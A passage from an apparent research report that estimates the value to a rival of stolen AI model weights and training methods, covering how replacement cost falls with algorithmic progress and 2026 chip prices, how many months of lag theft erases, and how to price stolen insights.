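The estimates of $0.5 billion to $5 billion all rest on what the owner paid, at the chip prices and with the methods of its own training period. A rival that steals the model a year later would otherwise have built an equivalent with newer methods and at newer prices, so its replacement cost on the date of the theft is:

*replacement cost = (original chip-hours ÷ improvement in methods since) × price the rival pays per chip-hour*

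Better methods reduce the number of chip-hours needed. The price of a given amount of computing usually falls too, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, but in 2026 it rose steeply.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers can't observe the efficiency of methods directly, so they usually take the growth in what AI systems can do, subtract the part explained by extra computing, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the way economists measure productivity.

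*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for pretraining. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and the amount of text it trained on. They then adjusted the equation so that each weight and each token counted for more every year, as though better methods had made the model larger and its training text longer. By fitting this equation to past models, they estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months with the actual computation held fixed (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means the computation needed for a given result fell 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

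That interval is wide, and there may be no single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the benefit of new methods depends heavily on the size of the training run. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one modern chip could finish in under a minute, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at perhaps 20-fold.

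They also found that most of the progress came from two changes. At 2023 levels of computing, the switch from older LSTM networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. If progress keeps coming in jumps like these, a stolen model could hold its value through a few years of small refinements, then lose most of it when somebody finds a better architecture.

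The same problem affects estimates based on test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training computation. Its main estimate assumes that new methods shift the whole line upwards, so they save the same proportion of computation at every scale. If new methods make the line steeper instead, they save more in large runs than in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case, in which better methods help only if a developer has enough computing to use them. A rival short of chips would then gain nothing from a large improvement in methods, and its replacement cost would stop falling.

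Patel and Han (2026) tested publicly known methods directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text cut the computation needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two improvements hardly interacted, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

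This is probably the best guide to what a rival gets for free, since anyone can download the texts and recipes. It's a weaker guide to frontier models, which use millions of times more computation. Patel and Han think careful filtering of text may matter less for large models. They also think much of the work on model design went into making large runs possible, which small experiments can't show.

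Developers can measure their own progress more precisely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how they do it. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well, and calls this a threefold gain. If it ran the new methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount it used in 2025, the gain might be 2.5-fold, because some of the new methods work best in large runs.

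To value a stolen 2025 model, the company would have to estimate the least computation needed to match it with 2026 methods. That would be less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and at that scale the gain would be a little under 2.5-fold. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains and suspects that they come from comparisons with the newest and largest runs. If so, the rumours overstate how fast the cost of replacing an older model falls.

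### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. All 13 models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's range is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

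A developer can lower its loss by using more computation on a larger run, which doesn't make last year's model any cheaper to build. The loss figures therefore don't show that stolen models now lose value seven times as fast. If methods had been improving threefold a year, seven times that pace would be 3⁷, or about 2,200-fold a year. Together with cheaper hardware, that would cut a $500 million replacement cost to $9 million in six months, a far steeper fall than the loss figures support. To calculate a rate of decay from the loss, an analyst also needs to know how much computation each model took and how much the older methods would have needed.

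A backlog of research at OpenAI may also explain the break. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In that case the break reflects OpenAI's troubles more than the pace of the field, and a competitor whose pretraining had never stalled would see no sudden drop in its costs. This is only a forum comment, but other data fit it fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that two broad indexes of capability show no matching break.

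The flat stretch before 2026 is just as easy to misread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came almost three years apart. He also raises doubts about the measurements, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period and tested on a small sample.

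But even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of the progress in those years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Anyone valuing a stolen GPT-4 by its loss would have thought its value had barely fallen between 2023 and 2025.

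OpenAI's figures are a good reason to include a fast case in the decay calculation. They don't provide a number for it.

### The decay calculation

For hardware, a common rule of thumb is Moore's law, under which chips double in performance every two years. Gundlach and colleagues express it as a 32-fold gain over ten years, which is 1.4-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, close to the middle of the 2024 estimate, a dollar spent on training goes 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as far after one year. For a model whose final training run cost $500 million:

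*replacement cost after t years = $500 million ÷ 4.2ᵗ*

After half a year, the cost is divided by the square root of 4.2, about 2.05, and falls to $244 million. After a full year it is $119 million. At this rate the cost halves about every six months.

The next table holds hardware improvement at 1.4-fold a year and varies how quickly methods improve. The slow and fast cases are the two ends of the 2024 interval, and the last row uses the rumoured tenfold gain.

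| Yearly improvement in the rival's methods | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $423 million | $357 million | $255 million |
| 1.8-fold | $315 million | $198 million | $79 million |
| 3-fold | $244 million | $119 million | $28 million |
| 6.3-fold | $168 million | $57 million | $6 million |
| 10-fold | $134 million | $36 million | $3 million |

The uncertainty grows quickly with time. After six months, the remaining saving in the slow case is about twice that in the fast case, and after two years it is about twelve times as large. A poor guess about the rate is therefore acceptable when estimating the saving from a recently trained model, but not from a two-year-old one.

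The top row describes a rival that never learns any of the new methods. A year after the training run, stealing the weights saves it three times as much as it saves a rival that has kept up. But the row still assumes that the rival knew everything the owner knew when the owner trained the model, which is generous. If the rival is instead always one year behind in methods, and methods improve threefold a year, replacing the model on the day the owner finished it would have cost the rival $1.5 billion. A year later, it has caught up with the methods the owner used, chips provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and the cost is $357 million. This is the same as in the top row, although this rival's costs are falling much faster.

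The formula works less well for the other research that a thief avoids having to do. The cost of repeating an experiment falls as computing gets cheaper, but it can also drop to zero as soon as somebody publishes the result. If the whole $2.0 billion in the middle estimate did shrink 4.2-fold a year, it would be $476 million after twelve months.

### When chips become more expensive

The assumption that hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper every year would have been badly wrong in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nvidia had launched the chip in 2022, so it should have been losing value. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to a surge in demand from AI companies, which also pushed up the prices of memory chips, fibre-optic cables and data-centre space.

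Prices kept rising after that, though unevenly. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100's hourly rate on one trading platform rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

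The answer also depends on which price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. For newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for the B300. In early September, 정 had put the B200 at $6.75.

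For a rival that had learned no new methods since Grok 4's release in July 2025, replacing the model had become more expensive by October 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the training run cost $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours at about $2 an hour. The same hours would cost $674 million at October 2026's transaction price and $868 million at the median advertised rate.

A rival whose methods had improved threefold a year over those fifteen months would need only about 62 million H100-hours, or about $170 million at $2.74 an hour. If chips had become 1.4 times better value each year, as the decay formula assumes, the cost would have been about $80 million. Better methods still outweighed the rise in chip prices, but the rise made the rival's cost roughly double the formula's estimate.

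### Scarcity prices and export controls

Even $2.74 may be too low, because it is the price for customers who managed to find chips. SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of chip in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the firm's rental index as a weighted average of prices across many cloud companies and marketplaces. That average is useful for pricing an ordinary rental, but a rival would need nearly 29,000 H100s at once to use 62 million chip-hours in three months. An order that large would probably push the price up, and suppliers might not be able to fill it.

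*B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported in June that buying chips was slow too, with a wait of 12 to 15 months for delivery of 1,000 chips. In the threefold case, the replacement cost would fall by more than three quarters during that wait. A rival that starts without chips therefore can't really choose between stealing a model today and building one at today's cost.

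For a Chinese rival, American export controls come on top of the shortage. The rival may have to pay a middleman a premium, rent chips abroad, use slower chips that the rules allow, or do without. 中财网 says that cloud companies in China and elsewhere had raised their prices for AI computing by up to 34% that year. It attributes the increases to supply-chain costs, so the figure shows that the shortage was widespread but can't be used to estimate how much the controls add to the price. That amount would be the difference between what a Chinese buyer and an unrestricted buyer pay for the same chip at the same time.

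A better price for a rival in this position is the scarcity price, which is what it would have to give up to get one more chip-hour. If the rival can buy from a middleman, this includes the middleman's premium. If it can't buy at all, the price is the value of the work it would have to take off the chips it already has.

Suppose a rival has 10,000 H100s that each earn $6 an hour serving customers, and that replacing a stolen model would take 62 million chip-hours. At the market price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the theft saves it $170 million. If it could rent as many extra chips as it needed at a 50% premium, the saving would be about $255 million, since renting would cost it less than turning customers away. If it could get no more chips at any price, it would have to divert its own from serving customers. The saving would then be about $370 million, and the market price would understate it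 by more than half.

When the displaced work has no market value, as in a military research programme, even the scarcity price is guesswork, so it's better to report the computing saved. The theft saves this rival 62 million chip-hours, which would have occupied all of its 10,000 chips for about 260 days.

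## How many months of a rival's lag would theft erase?

A theft that saves a rival 260 days of computing may bring it closer to the frontier by more or less than 260 days. The rival may be a few weeks from finishing an equally good model, or so far behind that it couldn't have started one. To estimate the time saved, an analyst has to measure the capability gap between the two developers' models and convert it into months.

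### From test scores to months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number for each model. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability:

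*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models even if they were given different tests.

Epoch AI's plot of the best score against release dates can be used to convert points into months. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's data, which run to 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. An eight-point gap equals 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months at the recent pace, but would have equaled 16 months at the older one.

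Individual models score above or below the trend. For a frontier model released in mid-July 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval ran from 160 to 169 points, a range equal to seven months of progress.

### The measured gaps

American developers built every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

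Nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is similar. Epoch AI put this gap at four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026, and at eight points (90% range 7 to 11). In October 2025, it had found a gap of three months and about seven points.

At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap corresponds to a lag of 6.9 months, which is longer than the four-month figure. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a follower has caught up. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculates the index from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treats the two models as level if the open-weight one comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central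 estimate, the lag would be six months. The six-month figure is better for valuing a theft, because a model that wins in only 5% of resamples is probably worse.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is a good test of the different methods. On the index it fell between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its lag was therefore more than the 4.4 months measured against GPT-5.4 Pro, which it hadn't matched, and less than the 5.3 months measured against GPT-5.3 Codex, which it had passed. scaling01 also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models, and the lines were 6.1 months apart.

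scaling01 prefers trend lines, since they use more of the data and don't jump every time somebody releases a model. Their weakness is that they smooth over sudden changes, so a real Chinese breakthrough would at first look like a fluke.

scaling01 was working with a preliminary score of 155.5. By September Epoch AI had K3 at 157.3 (90% range 154.7 to 159.7), still between the same two OpenAI models. Epoch AI's trend line crossed 157.3 around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3 came out. Taking the ends of the score's range instead gives anything from 3.1 to 7.3 months, before allowing for any error in the trend.

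The choice of index matters even more. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with the nearest models and 2.9 months behind when measured by trend lines. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

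As with K3, the estimated lag of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 depends on which index is used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's index matches GLM-5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro, which was 6.9 months older.

### Subtracting the time to deploy

These gaps all look backwards. They measure how long ago the frontier was where the rival is now, while a thief's saving depends on how long the rival would need to get to where the owner is now. That depends on the rival's own pace:

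*months erased = (capability gap ÷ rival's points per year × 12) − months to deploy*

Suppose a rival is eight points behind and improves at 14 points a year, so its lag is 6.9 months. If it needs two months to get a stolen model working, the theft erases 4.9 months of that lag.

A rival that is improving faster gains less from theft, because it would close the gap sooner on its own. On scaling01's trend lines, the Chinese developer Z.ai was improving at 16.2 points a year. At that pace it would close an eight-point gap by itself in 5.9 months, and the theft would erase 3.9 of those months. The table keeps the gap at eight points and varies the pace and the time to deploy.

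| Rival's progress per year | Lag | Months erased with 2 months to deploy | Months erased with 4 months to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 9.6 months | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 14 points | 6.9 months | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 16.2 points | 5.9 months | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 points | 4.8 months | 2.8 | 0.8 |

If Z.ai improved by 20 points a year instead of 14, its lag would be 30% shorter, but the theft would erase 42% fewer months because deployment would still take two months. A faster rival probably has better engineers and would also deploy sooner. If Z.ai needed only one month to deploy, the theft would again erase 4.9 months.

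The two-month figure is an assumption. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that a government whose model gains a new military capability could field it in "weeks, not years". But that claim is about a country's own model, which its engineers already know how to run, and Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls on China.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates the open-weight gap at 7 to 11 points. At a pace of 14 points a year, and with two months to deploy, a theft would erase between 4.0 and 7.4 months of lag. Estimates of a single company's pace can depend on one model. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic improves by 25 points a year if the trend includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April 2026, and by 18.1 if it doesn't.

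Each month that passes before the theft also takes a month off the gain, since the rival is catching up anyway. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 and forecast that Moonshot would reach that level around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the model's release (90% range 7.1 to 10.6). If Moonshot needed two months to deploy the stolen model, stealing it on the day of release would have saved 6.6 months, and stealing it on 16 July, when K3 came out, would have saved 3.3.

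### Tests that flatter followers

Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low. If a rival needs two months to deploy a stolen model, theft erases three months of a five-month lag and seven months of a nine-month lag.

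Companies can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to scaling01, the list included no tests of hacking, very long texts or serious mathematics. On Epoch AI's difficult FrontierMath test, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

A general index may not measure the capabilities a thief wants. For a thief interested in hacking, the relevant gap is in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's government AI institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in August. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best one, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index.

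OpenAI has proposed perplexity as another measure. It is the pretraining loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Kaplan's objection that the loss ignores reinforcement learning also applies to perplexity. By this measure, a rival with a model as good as GPT-4o would gain almost nothing by stealing o3, although the two models are 18 points apart on Epoch AI's index.

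### Unreleased models and training time

Comparing released models leaves out any that the owner hasn't released yet. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its partners did and three and a half months before the public release of a comparable model, Claude Fable 5. scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been final. Even so, a thief inside Anthropic's network could have been months ahead of a thief who waited for a public release.

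The rival may also have unreleased models, which would make its true lag shorter than it looks. An outsider can therefore misjudge how advanced either side is.

A theft spares the rival a training run, but the rival's lag already includes the time for that run, so adding the two would count it twice. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods.

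Long training runs are also a reason not to rely too much on a smooth trend. Suppose two rivals are both eight points behind. One will finish training an equivalent model in two months, so stealing a model that takes two months to deploy saves it no time. The other hasn't started a six-month run and will need another month for testing, so the same theft saves it five months.

### The model anyone can download

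A thief with no AI laboratory cannot catch up through its own research, so its lag is the time until somebody publishes the weights of a model as good as the stolen one.

Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much because he puts this lag at only a couple of months. Under the formula, a thief that takes two months to deploy the stolen model would gain nothing, which strengthens his argument. A free model is probably also easier to deploy, because hosting companies already offer it and other users have fixed many of its problems.

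The reasoning is sound, but the gap in 2026 was larger than a couple of months. If the lag is six months, Epoch AI's stricter figure, a thief that needs two months to deploy the stolen model gains four months. The eight-point difference in quality is also substantial, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A thief with a particular use in mind may find that the free model can't do the job at all.

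The argument doesn't apply to unreleased models that speed up AI research, which Banerjee considers much better targets. The supply of free models could also shrink or end. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are already starting to keep the weights of their best models private. If that continues, the gap between stolen and free models will grow even if the gap between China and the United States doesn't.

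Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought that tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. If deploying a stolen model still took two months, a theft would then erase 10 to 22 months of the rival's lag, so a longer lead would give rivals much more reason to steal.

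### How long the gain lasts

A stolen model doesn't improve by itself, but its owner keeps training new ones. Suppose the owner has 160 points and the rival has 152, both improve at 14 points a year, and the rival takes two months to deploy the stolen model.

| Months after theft | Owner's best model | Rival's best without theft | Rival's best with theft | Gap with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 152.0 | 152.0 | 8.0 |
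| 2 | 162.3 | 154.3 | 160.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 164.7 | 156.7 | 160.0 | 4.7 |
| 6.9 | 168.0 | 160.0 | 160.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 174.0 | 166.0 | 166.0 | 8.0 |

The stolen model is better than the rival's own for 4.9 months, which is the number of months erased. Then the rival's own work catches up, and the lag returns to 6.9 months. If the rival used those 4.9 months to break into foreign networks or win customers, it may keep those benefits, but it is no closer to the frontier.

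The gain would last if the rival could build on the stolen model. If it improved the model by 14 points a year from the day it got the model running, it would stay 2.3 points behind, and the theft would permanently reduce its lag from 6.9 months to two. But building successors takes methods, data and chips, and the weights supply very little of these.

The rival could also keep stealing. If it copied the owner's newest model every four months and took two months to deploy each one, its lag would swing between two and six months and average four. It would never catch up this way, because every stolen model is already two months old when the rival starts using it.

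Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that the prospect of theft makes the measured lead a poor guide to the future. If very powerful AI arrives soon, he expects American companies' security to be too weak to stop China from stealing key models and methods, and he would expect the United States to do the same if the positions were reversed. China's theft would leave the two countries roughly equal except in computing power, how quickly they adapt stolen models and how well they use them. Greenblatt thinks computing power matters most, partly because AI can help with the other two.

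His conclusion depends on a forecast about security, and he doesn't extend it to every model. He expects the first models that can replace top human experts to be stolen, but thinks security will probably have improved enough to protect vastly superhuman ones.

If Greenblatt is right that thefts are likely, each one is worth less. Suppose the rival in the table would have stolen a newer model three months later anyway and had it running in month five. The first theft then gives it a better model only from month two to month five, so it erases three months instead of 4.9. Valuing each theft as if no others would happen counts some months twice.

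### Calendar delay and capability delay

A six-week delay to a training run can set a developer back by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, modelled Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks while continuing its other research. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later at the median, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

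A shorter delay can matter more if it slows research. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. In the group's model, keeping up this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both delays are medians of wide distributions.

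The same difference applies to a theft, which in effect makes a training run finish earlier. If it spares a rival a six-week run, the rival can use that model six weeks sooner, less the time to deploy it. But the rival's researchers would have kept improving their methods during those six weeks, so its later models might arrive only a few days earlier.

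## What are stolen methods, code and data worth?

Stolen algorithmic insights can improve every model a rival trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it one finished model, which the owner will soon surpass. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training technique that made language models much better at following instructions. A rival that stole it before its inventors published it would not have gained a model it could run immediately, but it could have made each of its later models more useful if it had the chips, data and engineers to train them. A thief without those resources could have sold the technique to a company that had them.

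### Six properties and no price

The same RAND report lists six properties of an insight:

| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much information a thief would have to copy |
| Access | How many of the owner's staff work with the insight |
| Medium and location | Whether it is in code, documents or people's heads |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from how a model behaves |
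| Transferability | Whether it works with other models, chips and tasks |
| Shelf life | How long it stays useful and exclusive |

Transferability and shelf life affect what an insight is worth to a thief, while the other four factors on the list affect how hard it is to protect. An insight's size is a poor guide to its value, since someone could give away something as important as the transformer in a few sentences over the phone.

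Transferability matters because rivals have different equipment. A technique for using Nvidia chips more fully may be useless on Chinese chips, while a better way of filtering text should help on any chip. An insight's shelf life ends when something better replaces it or when the rival would have found it independently, whichever comes first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can take from weeks to years. A stolen technique is also worth less if it is observable, meaning the rival could have worked it out from the owner's released model.

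The report doesn't estimate the dollar value of insights, because it is a guide to what protection they would need against a given attacker. Other matters, such as how likely others are to make the same discovery, are outside its scope. The closest it comes is a fictional scenario in which a training recipe is worth "hundreds of millions of dollars" in saved computing, but it shows no calculation for that figure.

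Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025 that there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He didn't explain the number either, but it can be checked by estimating how much computing an insight is equivalent to.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual conversion is the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more computation would give the same improvement without the insight. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

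1. Train a model without the new method, using an amount of computation C, and measure its performance.
2. Train another with the method and the same C, and measure that.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to match the better result without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and the new method does as well as one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no new method, the gain is 5. Its value to a rival is then:

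*yearly value = yearly spending on the computing it improves × (compute-equivalent gain − 1)*

Suppose a rival steals six months' worth of new methods when methods improve threefold a year. Its computing becomes 1.73 times as productive (the square root of 3, for half a year's improvement). If the rival spends $1 billion a year on computing, it gets results that would otherwise cost $1.73 billion, so the methods are worth about $730 million a year.

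Amodei's figure looks reasonable by this test. A method with a gain of only 1.1 is worth $100 million a year to a company that spends $1 billion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so a 2% improvement would have been worth $100 million to it. A method's value depends on how much its user spends, so the method with a gain of 1.1 is worth only $5 million a year to a rival that spends $50 million.

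The $730 million estimate assumes that the rival wants the better results and would have paid for them. If the rival would rather get its old results for less, it needs only $577 million of computing and saves $423 million. The estimate also assumes that the methods improve everything the rival does with its chips. If $400 million of its computing goes to serving customers and the methods help only with training, the gain applies to the other $600 million and is worth about $440 million.

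The conversion can produce absurd prices for narrow improvements. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. If the original model had cost $1 million to train, the formula would value the technique at $3.9 billion for that one model. Nobody would have paid that much or needed to, since the extra training took only about 0.3% of the original computation. A much better estimate is what a rival would have had to spend on research to discover the technique.

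Some methods also reduce the computation needed for training but increase the computation needed to use the model. In one of the studies that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a program picked the best of 100 attempted answers to each mathematics problem. This method had a gain of more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation, so a rival with few chips might benefit little from it.

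Thieves may take many methods at once, and multiplying the methods' separate gains overstates the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an experiment on small models in which the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold. The 44-fold gain calculated earlier from Patel and Han's results is too high for the same reason. When they compared the 2019 text and recipe directly with those of 2025, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

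### Subtracting rediscovery

The rival gains $730 million a year from the stolen methods until it would have had them anyway. How long that takes varies a lot, and the evidence comes from a few cases.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two cases. One is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design came close to reproducing it within seven months. Their version scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much computation. A thief with DeepMind's full methods might therefore still have had some advantage after seven months, but would have lost it almost immediately, because DeepMind published the details on the same day as the academics published theirs.

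The other case is reasoning models. Several developers released their own within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and some used several times less computation. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had one working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Those times run from the announcement, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 a while earlier. If a thief had taken the method five months before the announcement, and competitors needed three months after it, the thief would have had an eight-month head start. So methods behind unannounced products are worth more than these quick reproductions suggest.

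The next table applies different rediscovery times to the $1 billion rival. The last column assumes the rival's engineers need a month to get the stolen methods working.

| Rival would have found the methods after | Value if usable at once | Value if usable after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $183 million | $122 million |
| 6 months | $366 million | $305 million |
| 12 months | $732 million | $671 million |

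If the rival would have found the methods itself in three months, the theft is worth at most a quarter of the yearly figure. It is worth that much only if the rival would have found nothing until the last day. If the rival would have closed the gap steadily over the three months, the theft is worth about $83 million, even if the rival could use the stolen methods immediately.

Epoch AI points out that a company that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. The company would have to do this whether it stole the method or discovered it, so training delays the gain but doesn't reduce it.

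A rival may not have to rediscover all of a recipe, even without stealing it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. Even five may overstate DeepSeek's share, since developers tend to cite their own work. A thief who took the recipe before DeepSeek published it would mostly have obtained techniques developed elsewhere.

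### Gains that depend on scale

An owner usually measures a method's gain in its own large training runs, and a rival with less computing power may gain less from it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* interprets Gundlach and colleagues' results as showing that the transformer's gain over the older LSTM design was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper extrapolates a gain of 352 from switching to an early kind of transformer at 2023 computing budgets.

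Suppose the stolen methods have a gain of 1.73 in the owner's largest runs but only 1.3 in runs a tenth of that size, the largest the rival can afford. The methods are then worth $300 million a year to the $1 billion rival instead of $730 million, before subtracting rediscovery.

This correction doesn't apply to every method. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the smaller changes they tested, such as better ways of adjusting the weights, helped about equally at every scale they tried. But their models were tiny, with at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating the results by five orders of magnitude.

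A method that helps only in large runs is also hard to recognise as useful. A rival that steals it and tries it on a small model may see no benefit, or even a worse result, and discard it. The owner's records of what worked at full scale could then be worth more than the method's code, because the rival could use them to avoid an expensive test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found so many methods suited to large-scale computing because they expected to keep adding computing power. If so, researchers with less computing power could look for methods that suit smaller scales. A rival short of chips might gain more from stealing those methods, if any exist, than from stealing a frontier developer's recipe.

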